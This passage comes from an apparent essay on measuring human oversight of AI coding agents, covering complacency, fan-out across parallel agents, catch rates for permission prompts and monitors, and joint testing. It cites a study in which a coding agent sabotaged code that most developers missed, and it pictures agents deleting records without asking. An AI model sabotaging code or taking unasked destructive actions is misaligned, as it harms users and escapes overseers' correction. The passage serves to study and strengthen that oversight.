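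These results are a problem for the three-part proposal, because consistency makes an agent easier to predict but may also make its operator less likely to notice when it fails. The evidence comes from simulated gauges and a computer that missed at least one malfunction in eight, so the size of the effect with today's agents is unknown. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit operators' performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% reliable.

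People can also lose track of a system when they only watch it, which is called the **out-of-the-loop problem**. An operator then needs time to work out what is happening before she can take over. Richard and colleagues summarise research in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. In the model, both *h* and *t* would fall.

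The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes recovery time as a common measure of how well people and AI cope with unexpected conditions. The shop could measure it by setting off an alarm while the developer is doing other work and timing how long she takes to work out what the agent has done and choose the right response. Timing only how fast she presses the stop button would leave out most of the difficulty.

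### One operator, several agents

So far the operator has had one system to watch, but many developers now run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced developers, eight of whom said they usually ran three coding sessions in parallel. They sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

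Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance the **fan-out**. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drones, describes estimates based on activity time, which is how long a robot keeps working before it needs attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it. In its simplest form,

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

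If each of the shop's agents works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of the developer's time, she can keep about four of them busy. But she then spends all her time on agents that ask for help and has none left to notice one that is deleting the wrong records without asking. Agents may also need her at the same moment. Fan-out is therefore a better guide to how much work she can keep going than to how much she can oversee.

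Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the number of robots one person can supervise varies too much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour for a universal limit to be practical. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the operator's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

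In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) had gamers and navigators supervise one or three simulated ships, with 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical situation. Participants did worse with three ships, with less time, or without decision-support software. Neither group did better overall. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

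A sudden change in the number of agents may also be a problem. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked what colour it was. In the study with larger changes, people were less accurate when the number of drones had risen by at least eight since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. Small changes had no clear effect. This task is very different from supervising a coding agent, but the result is a reason to test the developer when the number of agents suddenly rises as well as when it is steady.

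Better software can help people manage more agents. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried it on short coding tasks. They completed 63% more tasks per minute (0.45, up from 0.27), and the largest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3 on average. They also found it easier to keep track of the agents. But their ratings of how much control they had, and of how successfully they redirected agents, did not improve significantly.

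The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in control. Still, a company that used the tool to run more agents would have more actions to oversee, without evidence that its developers could correct them any better. Richard and colleagues describe a military version of this problem, in which a system continually reassigns tasks as conditions change. The faster the system produces decisions, the more each officer has to review, and officers have the least time to intervene when the most is happening.

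### When improving one part weakens another

Improving one part can therefore worsen another. Showing the operator more actions raises *q*, but also gives her more prompts to read. Suppose the shop doubles *q* from 0.5 to 1 and her catch rate falls from 13.6% to 5%, the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts. The share of harmful actions that gets through rises slightly, from 18.8% to 19.1%, even though she now sees every action that the limits don't block.

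Tighter limits could also make her less careful, which would matter more if she had been catching many of the harmful actions. At the starting point in the table, raising *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 would still cut the share that gets through to 10%, even if she stopped paying attention. But if she had been catching 90% of the harmful actions she saw, only 11.9% would have been getting through. If the shop then raised *b* to 0.85 and she stopped looking, that share would rise to 15%.

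A display or an aid can have a similar effect. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed made people more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Alberdi et al. (2009) drew on a case in cancer detection to study how people who use computer aids come to overlook things. If an aid marks suspicious areas on a scan, a reader may assume that an unmarked area is clear, even one she would have examined without the aid.

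Improving one part can also strengthen another. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, so the catch rate was about 44%, compared with 6% without the warning. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the monitor helped much more, by prompting people to look, than it would have if the two checks were independent. Some of the developers who overrode or ignored the warning said they "didn't dwell on" it. Blocking the code automatically would have prevented more harm, but any false alarms would have blocked safe code too.

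### Testing the parts together

Supporters of measuring oversight in parts have a good reply to these problems, which is to test the parts together. The shop could plant the same faults under four arrangements, combining strict or loose limits with the old or new permission prompt. If the new prompt cut the share of faults that get through by six percentage points with loose limits and by one point with strict limits, the five-point difference would measure how much the value of one part depends on the other.

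Joint tests can also reveal differences that separate scores don't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. But to reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

These experiments have to be large. Testing two versions of each of the model's four factors requires 16 arrangements, and detecting that one part changes the effect of another takes about four times as many observations as detecting an equally large effect of a single part. The results also go out of date. The National Academies want users to test software before each update, particularly when the update changes how they interact with the system. They also note that researchers still have to establish the reliability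 and validity of many measures of trust and understanding.

Even joint tests can be too noisy to help. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, in which seven produced effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. They argue that testing components separately supports a conclusion about the whole system only if each component behaves much the same inside the system and testers know how the components interact. Groups of agents often meet neither condition. In one of their scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them.

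The same reasoning applies to a person working with an agent, but Richard and colleagues don't assess whether existing methods can show that an operator is able to supervise the agent, partly because this requires studies of people, which their review didn't cover. Their broad review of military testing therefore doesn't establish how to combine evidence about the operator with evidence about the system.

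The shop can make testing less work by testing each part on what the previous parts let through. To estimate a catch rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, it would need roughly 460 planted faults. If limits block 89% of dangerous commands, the shop would have to start with more than 4,000 for that many to get through. It could run them all through the limits without involving the developer, then show her only those that pass, spread over months of ordinary work or shared among several colleagues. Whenever it changed the limits, it would have to choose new faults, because different ones would get through.
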